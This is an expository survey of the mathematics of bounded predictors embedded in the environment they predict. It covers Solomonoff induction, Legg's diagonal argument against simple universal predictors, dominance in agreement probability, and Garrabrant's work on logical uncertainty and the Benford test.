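# Formal models of bounded predictors embedded in the environment they predict

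## What changes when the predictor is part of what it predicts

A predictor is an algorithm that reads what has happened so far and outputs the next symbol, or a probability for it. The environment is the process that generates those symbols. The classical theory of prediction assumes that the predictor can compute for as long as it likes and that it sits outside the environment, so nothing about it affects what comes next. Neither assumption holds for a predictor on a real machine, which has limited time and memory and is part of the world it predicts. People act on its forecasts, and other machines in that world may run the same program. Researchers in computability theory, statistics, game theory and artificial intelligence have built formal models of this situation, each of which includes some of these difficulties and assumes others away.

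### Dualistic and embedded models

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, together with every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she is trying to influence.

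Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Embedded agents lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything around them. These features are connected. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear which outputs are the agent's own.

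Mathematically, a model of the environment alone takes the agent's actions as an outside input. The joint model in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) instead describes actions and observations together as one process with no outside input.

Demski and Garrabrant write about agents, which choose actions, whereas a predictor only issues forecasts. Three consequences of embedding carry over all the same.

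An embedded predictor is smaller than its world. A dualistic reasoner can store every candidate environment in full detail and rule out those that the observations contradict. An embedded one cannot store even one candidate in full detail, because a complete model of the world would include the predictor and therefore the model itself. As Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of the same material from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that a complete description of the world could still fit if it were short. A small reasoner might know the true laws of physics and the exact initial conditions but lack the time to work out their consequences more than very roughly.

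If the environment contains the predictor or a copy of it, a forecast of the environment is partly a forecast of the predictor's own output. The predictor cannot make this forecast by running a copy of itself, because that copy would run another copy, and so on without end. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) make self-prediction central to their theory. Their agents assign probabilities to their own future actions as well as to their observations, while the standard "decoupled" agent treats its own behaviour as separate from the world.

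Finally, the output may affect the outcome. Suppose that announcing the probability p for an event causes the event to happen with probability g(p). A forecast is then correct only if g(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of g. For example, suppose the event has probability 0.2 if the predictor announces nothing, and g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p if it announces p. Announcing 0.2 makes the true probability 0.3, while announcing 0.4 makes it 0.4, so 0.4 is the only correct forecast. Some environments have no fixed point. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a map of a road still under construction, where the builders see the map and deliberately build a different route. No map they see can be accurate, even though the finished road will have a definite route.

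### Predictors and environments as algorithms

In most of the formal models, the environment is an algorithm, as the predictor is. A deterministic environment outputs one fixed sequence of bits, while a stochastic one fixes only the probability of each next symbol, given the history. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) illustrates the stochastic kind with a fair coin, which gives heads probability 0.5 whatever came before, and the deterministic kind with a deck of cards in a set order, which gives probability 1 to one particular next card. Treating both the predictor and the environment as algorithms also makes it possible to model embedding. A program is a finite string, so an environment can store the predictor's program, run it, and let the result influence the next bit.

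A time bound limits how many steps the predictor may take before its nth prediction, as a function of n. Under the bound 2^n, the predictor has 1,024 steps for the tenth prediction and just over a million for the twentieth. Theorists usually ignore constant factors, which depend on details of the machine, and write O(f(n)) for "at most some constant times f(n)". The environment may well need more steps to produce its nth bit than the predictor has to guess it. In that case the predictor cannot find the bit by running the environment, even if it has the complete source code.

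This creates logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to compute. Ordinary probability theory does not account for it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an observer who knows exactly which algorithm a computer runs but is unsure of its output. The observer may be unsure because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and they have not done the calculation. Only the second uncertainty is logical, because the observer could resolve it by thought alone.

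A reasoner with limited time will break the laws of probability. If A implies B, the laws require B to be at least as probable as A. Let B be a true statement about a digit of π. Since B is a mathematical truth, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a reasoner who obeys the laws must be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before computing the digit. So a forecast of 50% for a bit from a deterministic environment can reflect the predictor's lack of time rather than any chance in the environment. A predictor with a looser time bound might rightly forecast 100% on the same data.

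### Scoring the match

Suppose the predictor forecasts each bit before seeing it. It gives "1" the probabilities 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the environment outputs 1, 0, 1, 1.

| Step | Actual bit | Probability of "1" | Probability of the actual bit | Log loss (bits) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.322 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.515 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.737 | 0.16 |
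| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.152 | 0.01 |

The agreement probability is the probability that the predictor and the environment output the same first n bits. If a predictor states probabilities instead of outputting bits, we can treat it as drawing each bit at random with the probabilities it has just stated. If it gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 to the four bits the environment outputs, it matches all four with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.302.

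The log loss is the sum, over the actual outcomes, of minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave each one. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log loss is minus the logarithm of the agreement probability. Here the loss is −log₂ 0.302 = 1.73 bits. A predictor that answers 0.5 every time has an agreement probability of 1/16 and a log loss of 4 bits.

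This identity gives dominance a concrete meaning. The definition in *logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class*, a post on the Alignment Forum, concerns a predictor L, a class of rival predictors and an environment E. L dominates the class if for every rival s there is a constant c such that

P(s, E, n) ≤ c · P(L, E, n),

where P(s, E, n) is the probability that s agrees with E on the first n bits. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns this into a statement about losses: the log loss of L never exceeds that of s by more than log₂ c. With c = 1,024 the predictor L may fall 10 bits behind its rival, but it never falls further behind, whether it makes a hundred predictions or a billion. A deficit of a hundredth of a bit per prediction looks smaller and is fatal to dominance, since it comes to 10,000 bits after a million predictions and keeps growing.

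The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which in the example is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.075. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) uses a different scale. It measures the distance between whole probability distributions, which counts both the error on "1" and the equal error on "0", so its score for the example would be 0.15.

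Log loss and the Brier score are both proper, meaning that a forecaster who knows the true probability minimizes the expected penalty by reporting it. Log loss penalizes overconfidence more heavily. If an outcome occurs that the predictor gave probability zero, the log loss is infinite, while the Brier penalty for that outcome is at most 1 and is averaged with the others.

A predictor is calibrated if events it forecasts at probability p happen with frequency p. If events it forecasts at 30% happen 80% of the time, it is badly calibrated. A predictor can be calibrated without detecting any pattern. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, one that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart present the classical decomposition that makes this precise, in which the Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures how far each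 forecast value lies from the average outcome on the occasions when the forecaster used it. The refinement score measures how much the outcomes still vary within each of those groups. On the alternating sequence, the constant answer 0.5 has a calibration score of 0 and a refinement score of 0.25. Calibration is also only meaningful over long sequences, because a forecast value must be used many times before its frequency can be estimated. In the four-step example, each value occurs only once.

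### The Solomonoff mixture

The usual benchmark for how well a predictor could do without any time bound comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s proposed averaging the predictions of all computable hypotheses, with more weight on the simpler ones.

Simplicity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string or sequence:

K(x) = the minimum of length(p) over all programs p with U(p) = x,

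where U is a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row, which a one-line loop prints, with a random thousand-digit number, for which the shortest program has to contain the number itself. The value of K depends on the choice of U, but only up to a constant, because a program for one universal machine runs on another after the addition of a translator of fixed length.

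The Solomonoff mixture assigns to a string x the value

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out programs that merely add unread bits to a shorter one. The term 2^(−length(p)) is the chance of producing p by flipping a coin for every bit, so M(x) is the probability that U prints something beginning with x when its input is pure noise. One extra bit of program length halves a program's weight. To predict, one divides: the probability that the next bit is 1, after x, is M(x1)/M(x). (Some programs stop printing at some point, so the values for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. Rescaling repairs this.)

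Rathmanner and Hutter also give a second form, which agrees with M up to a constant factor:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x),

where ν ranges over the computable environments, stochastic ones included, along with some technical extensions of them. Dominance is immediate from this formula. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) for each ν, and the log loss of the mixture exceeds that of ν by at most K(ν) bits. An example in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) is the sequence of all zeros. A machine that prints only zeros predicts it without loss, and the mixture does lose something, but never more than the complexity of that machine.

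The convergence guarantee is just as general, holding for data generated by any computable environment μ. Solomonoff proved that the expected squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all time steps, total at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. Because this total is finite over infinitely many steps, the differences must tend towards zero. For deterministic sequences, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) states that the number of wrong predictions is at most about 1.4 times the length in bits of any program that generates the sequence. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the mixture makes at most about 1,400 wrong predictions in total.

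No algorithm computes the mixture, because the sum includes every program whose output begins with x, and no general method can determine whether a program that has printed nothing yet will print x later or run forever without printing anything. A short proof uses a diagonal argument, which builds a computable sequence to defeat any given computable predictor. The mixture can still be approximated. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−length(p)) whenever a program p has finished printing x. The running total rises towards M(x) but does not show how close it is. A prediction is the quotient of two such totals, so its estimates can move up as well as down as they approach the right value. The prediction is limit computable, meaning that an algorithm's successive guesses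 converge to it without any sign that they have converged.

A real predictor can therefore at best approximate the mixture, and this weakens the guarantees much more in some environments than in others. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected log loss, on data drawn from the mixture itself, exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. Averaged over environments with their weights in the mixture, the extra squared error is only of the order of η. In one particular environment μ, however, the total error can reach the order of K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ), and Li and Teng prove that this worst case occurs for infinitely many environments. For example, a predictor might copy the mixture except after one opening string, to which the mixture gives a tiny probability q, where it replaces the next N predictions with coin flips. This adds very little to the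 average log loss, at most qN bits, but in a deterministic environment that begins with that string, the predictor guesses N times in a row. A predictor can thus perform well on average and still perform very poorly in a complex and therefore rare environment.

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) raises a related objection, that two computable approximations to Solomonoff mixtures can disagree forever. Defenders of the mixtures themselves accept that those built on different universal machines may disagree at first, but reply that they almost surely come to agree with enough data. This reply does not extend to the computable approximations, each of which gives probability zero to some computable sequence, though not necessarily the same one.

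### Grain of truth

All the convergence results depend on the reasoner's prior having a grain of truth, which means that it gives positive probability to the process that generates the observations, including the reasoner itself when it is part of that process. Meulemans and colleagues explain that under this condition, Bayesian predictions converge to the true probabilities, even in a world whose future does not resemble its past.

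A dualistic predictor can meet the condition easily. The Solomonoff mixture gives positive weight to every computable environment, so the environment only has to be computable. But the mixture itself is not computable, and a world that contains a machine running it will generally lie outside the class of environments it covers. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent built on the mixture, has the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant remark that it consists of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the environments it reasons about.

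The difficulty remains even when everything is computable, because the condition can become self-contradictory when several reasoners share a world. Demski and Garrabrant's example is rock-paper-scissors between two players who are trying to win and can each predict the other better than chance. If each correctly foresees the other's move, each changes its own, and the forecasts are wrong. In the game-theoretic solution, both players choose each move with probability 1/3, which leaves nothing to exploit. This solution assumes that the players already have a correct description of each other and does not explain how they could have learned it.

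If a reasoner without a grain of truth has a prior that gives a hypothesis h the weight π(h), its log loss still exceeds that of h by at most log₂(1/π(h)) bits. But Demski and Garrabrant note that its confidence can swing between hypotheses forever, its probabilities may not be calibrated, and its estimates of simple statistics such as an average can be arbitrarily bad.

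## Sequences built to defeat a given predictor

The simplest environment that contains its predictor stores the predictor's program, runs it at every step and outputs the opposite of the bit it predicts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this diagonal argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's search for a formal method of induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, restates it as a conflict between requiring a universal predictor to eventually detect every computable pattern and requiring it to be computable. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asks what the argument implies for predictors that only have to learn the simple patterns.

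### A program that inverts the predictor

In Legg's model the environment is a computable infinite sequence of bits x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The predictor is a program p that always halts and outputs a definite bit, not a probability. It may use as much time and memory as it likes. It learns to predict the sequence if there is some m such that

p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m.

To learn a sequence, a predictor must eventually stop making errors. It may make a billion errors first, and nobody needs to be able to tell that the last one has passed, but a predictor that errs once in every billion bits forever has not learned the sequence.

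Every computable sequence has a predictor that is hardly more complex than the sequence. The predictor counts the bits so far, runs the program that generates the sequence, and outputs the next bit. Some very simple predictors also learn very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros. This raises the question of whether a simple predictor could learn every computable sequence.

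Legg's Lemma 3.3 rules this out. Given any predictor p, define a sequence by

x₁ = 1 − p(empty string), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on.

Since p always halts, a program can compute every bit of this sequence, and p predicts every bit incorrectly. The program consists of the shortest program for p plus a fixed loop that runs p on the history and outputs the opposite of its prediction. If the loop has length c, the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c, and c is the same for every predictor.

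For example, suppose p guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The sequence starts with 1 because p guesses 0. p then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0, and then guesses 0, so the next bit is 1. The result is the simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A predictor that always guesses the opposite of the last bit gets every bit of this sequence right after the first. But if its first guess is also 0, the same construction defeats it with a sequence of all 1s.

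### Why a strong predictor must be complex

Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It does not learn the sequence built against it, so that sequence must have complexity greater than n. But the complexity of that sequence is at most K(p) + c. Therefore

K(p) > n − c.

Legg's Theorem 4.3 implies that a predictor must be at least about a million bits long to learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, however much time and data it has.

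The bound is nearly exact, because Legg also constructs a predictor of complexity about n + 2 log₂ n that learns all these sequences. Its code contains the number h of programs of length at most n that produce output forever. To predict after k bits, it runs all programs of length at most n in parallel until h of them have each produced k + 1 bits. It then picks one whose first k bits match the data and outputs that program's next bit. Early on, the h programs may include some that later stop. Once k is large enough, only the programs that run forever produce k + 1 bits, and any that generate a different sequence differ from the data within the first k bits.

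Without h, the predictor could not determine when to stop waiting for slow programs. Storing h takes about n bits, which accounts for the predictor's complexity. Needing h also makes the construction useless in practice, because no algorithm computes h from n. If one did, the predictor could compute h and would need only about log₂ n bits, which would contradict the theorem when n is large.

In the results so far, different simple predictors might fail on different sequences. Legg proves that for every n there is a single sequence, of complexity little more than n, that no predictor shorter than n bits learns. The proof uses a predictor that draws on a set of other predictors and always follows the one with the fewest errors so far. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what this combined predictor predicts. A small example uses a set of two, "repeat the last bit" and "reverse the last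 bit". Both predict 0 first, and ties go to "repeat the last bit".

| Step | Errors so far (repeat, reverse) | Rule followed | Guess | Actual bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | repeat | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | repeat | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | reverse | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2, 2 | repeat | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3, 2 | reverse | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 3, 3 | repeat | 1 | 0 |

The sequence continues 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The current leader makes an error at every step, so neither rule can stay ahead for long and both make errors forever. If we replace the two rules with all the predictors shorter than n bits, each of those predictors also makes errors forever.

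### Random guesses and limited resources

A predictor that tosses coins need not be wrong at every step, because the environment cannot compute the tosses in advance. But the environment can still compute the predictor's probabilities and output the less likely bit, so the predictor does no better than random guessing. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) makes this exact. The environment computes the probability of a 1 to within 1/6, since a program can compute a real number only to finite precision. It outputs 0 if the estimate is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The predictor then gives the actual bit a probability below 2/3 at every step, so it expects at least N/3 errors in N steps. Its log loss grows by at least log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits per step, while a predictor with the sequence built in has zero loss. Therefore no computable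 predictor can dominate all the others. David Oakes used a similar construction against calibration.

Limits on time and memory do not help the predictor either. The environment already has the history, so it can produce its next bit by running the predictor once and flipping the output. Legg points out that the argument works for any measure of complexity, including ones that count time or memory, as long as flipping a bit adds little complexity. If a predictor runs within a time bound, an environment allowed only slightly more time can defeat it.

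For some classes of predictors, the same kind of program that makes the predictions can also generate the defeating sequence. Leshem's example is the primitive-recursive predictors, roughly those whose programs fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts. Such programs always halt, though they may take an extremely long time. If each term of a sequence is the opposite of what one of these predictors forecasts from the earlier terms, the sequence is also primitive recursive, and another predictor in the class forecasts it perfectly. Hence no member of the class does nearly as well as every other member on every sequence.

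### What mathematics can prove about strong predictors

Legg's last theorem is about formal systems that can express statements of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n". Each such system has a threshold for n above which it can prove no true statement of this form, although infinitely many are true.

Suppose it did prove one. A short program could then search through all proofs in order until it found such a statement, and output the predictor p that the statement names. The search program needs a description of the formal system, which has a fixed length, and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. This makes p a predictor of complexity about log₂ n. But by Theorem 4.3 its complexity is at least about n, which is impossible once n is large. Legg estimates the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of the formal system and the reference machine. (Legg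 assumes only that the system is consistent. The proof needs a little more, namely that the statements of this form that it proves are true.)

Legg concludes that people cannot discover very powerful predictors mathematically and that developing them must at some point become mainly experimental. The theorem rules out only a proof that such a predictor learns to predict every sequence up to the stated complexity. Someone could still build one and use it successfully.

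### Environments without room for the predictor

The defeating environment has to run the predictor, and many environments cannot. Legg's paper describes a short predictor that learns a sequence if some program produces its nth bit within 2^n steps for all large n. After n bits, the predictor runs every program of length at most n for 2^(n+1) steps, discards those that contradict the data or have not produced a next bit, and predicts the next bit produced by the first remaining program. By n = 400, the limit of 2^n steps is about 10^120, which is the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of how many operations the universe can have performed. In practice, then, this very simple predictor learns every sequence that anyone could generate.

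This predictor avoids the diagonal argument because it takes longer to compute than the sequences it learns. It runs about 2^(n+1) programs for 2^(n+1) steps each, which takes about 4^(n+1) steps. An environment that inverts its predictions needs far more than 2^n steps per bit, so the guarantee does not cover that environment. The conclusion that powerful predictors must be complex therefore needs a qualification. If the environment has a time bound, a predictor can be both short and powerful, but it needs more computing time, and this one needs too much to run for long in practice.

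Leshem obtains the same kind of escape with a much better error bound. The "superpredictor" averages the forecasts of all primitive-recursive predictors, bringing them in gradually and giving more weight to those with fewer errors. On every sequence, its expected errors in N steps exceed those of predictor number e by at most

e(e + 1)/2 + √N · [ln((e + 1)(e + 2)) + 0.43].

For predictor number 10 and a million steps, this comes to about 5,400 extra errors, or roughly half a percent of the predictions. The superpredictor is computable but not primitive recursive, so no primitive-recursive environment can run it and output the opposite of each prediction, though a stronger environment can.

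*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) rules out by assumption an environment that defeats the predictor. At each step, the learner sees a data point and predicts its label, 0 or 1. An unknown process with a polynomial time bound generates the points, but the rule that labels them is fixed in advance, so it cannot react to the predictions. If the rule belongs to a class that is not too flexible (one of bounded VC dimension), a single algorithm errs on a vanishing fraction of steps, whichever such process generates the points. The assumption is reasonable for tasks such as classifying images, but not for forecasts that people can read and act on.

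Legg's theorem is also about the worst case. For any deterministic predictor, exactly one string of N bits makes it wrong at every step, and a fair coin produces that string with probability 2^(−N). Theorem 4.3 guarantees that a simple predictor fails on at least one simple sequence but does not establish how many others it learns. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, notes that the diagonal bound does not rule out guarantees over a fixed number of steps or for restricted classes of environments. An environment chosen without regard to the predictor is unlikely to be the one that defeats it. This is less reassuring for an embedded predictor, because other programs in its world may have its source code and benefit from its errors.

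### Regret bounds for universal predictors

A more hopeful result compares a predictor with its rivals on the same data. Regret is the amount by which a predictor's loss exceeds a rival's. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, bound the regret of a Solomonoff mixture that can consult a store of background data q, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. Write M^q for this mixture and L for log loss. Then for any data x and any rival predictor with program p,

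L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ I(p : x) + c,

where I(p : x) is the number of bits by which the mixture's loss on x would fall if it could consult p as well as q. The constant c depends only on the choice of universal machine.

So a rival can beat the mixture by a wide margin only if its code contains information about x that is missing from q. One example is a program with next year's sports results written into it. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that when a short program produces a rival from q and random bits, the rival's code contains, on average, at most a few bits more of such information than the short program's length. If all physical processes are computable, including those in an engineer's brain, then no engineer who starts from q can expect to design a much better predictor.

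The bound holds even for data chosen by an adversary. This is consistent with the diagonal argument because the mixture is incomputable. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that every computable predictor can still have unlimited regret against a rival predictor that confidently makes the opposite predictions in about the same computing time. Adding that rival to the predictor's mixture produces a slower predictor, which has a new rival of the same kind.

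The bound also depends on using log loss. On some sequences, the mixture gives every actual bit a probability of at most 1/2. Its log loss on N bits of such a sequence is between N and N plus a constant, which is barely worse than the loss of N for a predictor that always gives 0.5. If the score instead counts wrong guesses, and the mixture must predict the likelier bit each time, an adversary can make all N predictions wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" is right on at least half of the same bits, so the mixture's regret against one of them is at least N/2 and the bound fails.

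A predictor can also have low regret and still predict poorly, if every rival predicts poorly. To draw conclusions about accuracy, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that a computable process generates the data. The usual bound on the mixture's excess log loss then applies, except that the complexity of the process is measured given q. They consider this the weaker result because the process might not be simple.

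Generating a sequence that defeats the mixture requires approximating the mixture closely, which means waiting for even the slowest programs to halt. The time this takes grows faster than any computable function of the sequence's length. Computable environments cannot defeat the mixture because they cannot contain it, but they can contain, and therefore defeat, any predictor that runs on a real machine.

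## A predictor with less time than the process it predicts

An environment that inverts its predictor has to run the predictor, but an environment can also be hard to predict simply because it takes longer to run than the predictor has. Scott Garrabrant studied this case in 2015 and 2016, in a series of online posts and in papers with colleagues. The environment E is a program that outputs bits and ignores the predictions. The predictor has time to run E for the first few bits and look for patterns in them, but as n grows, these known bits fall further behind the nth bit, which it has to predict.

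### No predictor dominates its own time class

In *logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class*, Garrabrant scores predictors by their agreement probability and shows that, in general, no predictor that runs in O(f(n)) time dominates every predictor with the same time bound.

The proof takes f(n) = 2^n. Let g(n) be the number of times 2 divides n, so that g(7) = 0, g(12) = 2 and g(16) = 4. The nth bit of E is a pseudorandom coin flip that a program can compute in 2^n · g(n) steps. With fewer steps, no program predicts it better than chance. A predictor L that runs in O(2^n) time takes at most c · 2^n steps for some constant c, so it has to guess whenever g(n) is greater than c. Another predictor, with the constant c + 1, also runs in O(2^n) time but can compute the bits with g(n) = c + 1. On each of these bits it is certainly right, while L is right with probability 1/2,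 so the ratio of its agreement probability to L's doubles. Dominance requires this ratio to have an upper limit, but it has none because such bits recur forever.

Suppose L has the constant 2 and the rival has the constant 3. Over the first 160 bits they perform as follows.

| Positions n | g(n) | How many | L (2 · 2^n steps) | Rival (3 · 2^n steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not divisible by 8 | 0 to 2 | 140 | computes the bit | computes the bit |
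| 8, 24, 40, …, 152 | 3 | 10 | guesses | computes the bit |
| 16, 32, 48, …, 160 | 4 or more | 10 | guesses | guesses |

L agrees with E on all 160 bits with probability 2^(−20), and the rival with probability 2^(−10). The rival is therefore ahead by a factor of 2^10, which grows to 2^100 after 1,600 bits. A predictor with the constant 4 overtakes the rival in the same way.

Legg's proof builds a separate environment against each predictor, whereas here a single environment works against all of them. This is possible because each O(2^n) predictor has one fixed constant, even though the class contains predictors with arbitrarily large constants. The exact number of steps depends on the type of machine, but the argument only needs every O(2^n) predictor to have some value of g(n) beyond which it guesses. The post assumes that suitable pseudorandom coins exist and does not construct them.

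Garrabrant leaves open whether a predictor with the time bound f(n) can dominate every predictor with a bound h(n) that grows more slowly, meaning that h(n)/f(n) tends to 0. In a later comment on a post in the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant mentions an idea that answers most of this question. Let L choose one program s at random at the start, with probability w(s), and then output whatever s outputs. Its agreement probability is a weighted average of the programs' agreement probabilities. As with the Solomonoff mixture, L therefore dominates every s, with the constant 1/w(s), provided that f exceeds h by at least the logarithmic factor needed to simulate one machine on another. If s is too slow on some early bits, L guesses those and loses only another constant factor.

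This predictor never learns, so if it draws a bad program, it keeps that program forever. The probability it gives to any single bit is an average over all programs, including those the known bits have already contradicted. Dominance in agreement probability therefore does not imply that the individual forecasts are good.

### The Benford test

Judging individual forecasts requires questions that the predictor cannot answer in time but for which the right probability is clear. The second post of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* uses questions about the first digits of enormous numbers.

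Benford's law states that in many naturally occurring collections of numbers, the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The digit 1 therefore comes first with frequency log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301, and 9 with frequency 0.046. The powers of 3 provably follow the law. The version of the test in Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, uses a sequence of very large powers of 3, written 3↑ⁿ3. The rules are

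3↑¹k = 3^k, 3↑ⁿ1 = 3, and 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1)).

The number 3↑ⁿ3 is 27 for n = 1 and 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987 for n = 2. For n = 3 it is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of that number. Someone who has to answer quickly can only treat it as a typical power of 3, which starts with 1 with probability log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301. A predictor passes the Benford test if the probability it gives to "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" tends to log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

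Nobody has proved that these powers of 3 follow Benford's law, but any other fast-growing sequence that follows it would work as well. The original version uses the numbers n↑ⁿn. This adds a small complication, because when n is a power of 10, so is n↑ⁿn, and the right probability is then 1.

A programmer can pass the test by writing 0.301 into the program, so the test is informative only for a general method that receives no hint about first digits. In the full version, the environment therefore covers every sentence in the language of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, in a fixed order. The predictor has to estimate the probability that each sentence is provable, and the Benford sentences are scattered among the rest.

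*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why earlier theories of logical uncertainty do not help a predictor that must answer before it can compute the truth. Those theories describe how the probability of a sentence changes as computing time grows without limit. For a sentence about a number's first digit, that probability ends at 0 or 1, but the predictor has to answer sooner. If the question belongs to a class in which 25% of the answers have been "yes", a sensible quick answer is about 25%. The Benford test checks for such forecasts by holding the time bound fixed and following the forecasts along a sequence of sentences.

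### Sampling programs that fit the known bits

Garrabrant's first candidate, SIA ("Solomonoff Induction Inspired Approach"), adapts the Solomonoff mixture to a time bound. The original mixture would eventually find the program E, but E is too slow to use here, so SIA uses only faster programs. It predicts bit N within T(N) steps as follows.

1. It runs E for part of the available time and obtains the first n bits, where n is much smaller than N.
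2. It draws a random program M, with short programs much more likely than long ones. It also draws a time allowance, which lets M take some multiple of R(i) steps for bit i, where R is a smaller time bound than T. Large multiples are unlikely. If M takes too long over a bit, a coin toss replaces its answer.
3. It checks whether M outputs all n known bits correctly. If not, it returns to step 2.
4. It outputs the Nth bit of M.

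M may toss coins, so SIA's output is random too, and its forecast is the probability that it outputs 1. A program that just tosses fair coins matches n known bits with probability 2^(−n), so the number of attempts step 3 needs may grow exponentially with n. SIA therefore collects new bits of E very slowly.

The case for SIA is that if M answers the Benford sentences badly, a version of M that answers them with a coin of probability 0.301 and is otherwise unchanged should eventually outweigh it. The extra instruction makes the new program longer by a fixed number of bits, and so less likely in step 2 by a fixed factor. But the new program is more likely to match the known bits, by a factor that grows without limit as more Benford sentences come in. Garrabrant states that SIA passes a weak version of the test, in which every bit except those for the Benford sentences is 0, but the posts do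 not include the proof.

The argument overlooks that step 3 rewards a program for getting all the bits right together. A program can do better on this score by tying one answer to another. The post illustrates this with three sentences:

- a: "the first digit of n↑ⁿn is a 1";
- b: the same statement about a vastly larger number in the sequence;
- t: "a is true if and only if b is true".

With B = 0.301, the right probability for t before anyone has computed a or b is B² + (1 − B)² = 0.579, the chance that a and b are both true or both false. Suppose a program has to answer t at that stage and b much later, when it has had time to compute a. If a is true, b and t are either both true or both false. A program that answered "true" to t gains nothing by answering "false" to b, because one of the two answers would have to be wrong. By repeating its earlier answer, it risks an error once instead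 of twice. Step 3 therefore favours programs that tie b to t. They answer "true" to b with frequency 0.579 when a is true, and with frequency 0.421 when a is false, because they then reverse their answer to t. The frequency should be 0.301 in both cases.

Since a is true with probability 0.301, these two frequencies average 0.301 × 0.579 + 0.699 × 0.421 = 0.468. SIA's forecasts for b would be too high on average, as well as moving up and down for no good reason. One commenter under the post worked out the two frequencies but mistakenly gave their average as 0.301.

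The example also has a gap, because in the full list of sentences the program has to answer a at an early stage as well. It can then base its answer to t on its own guess about a, answering "true" with probability 0.301 if it guessed that a is true and 0.699 if it guessed that a is false. All three sentences then receive the right frequencies. Garrabrant fixes this by removing the sentences of type a from the environment, so that the program never has to guess them.

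A month later, Garrabrant (2015), in another post of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, gave a cleaner example. Let f(n) be a bit that takes 2^n steps to compute and that looks, to any faster program, like a coin that gives 1 with probability 1/3. The environment is

E(2k) = f(2k) and E(2k + 1) = f(2k + 1) XOR f(10^k),

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. The sampled programs may take about k² steps for bit k.

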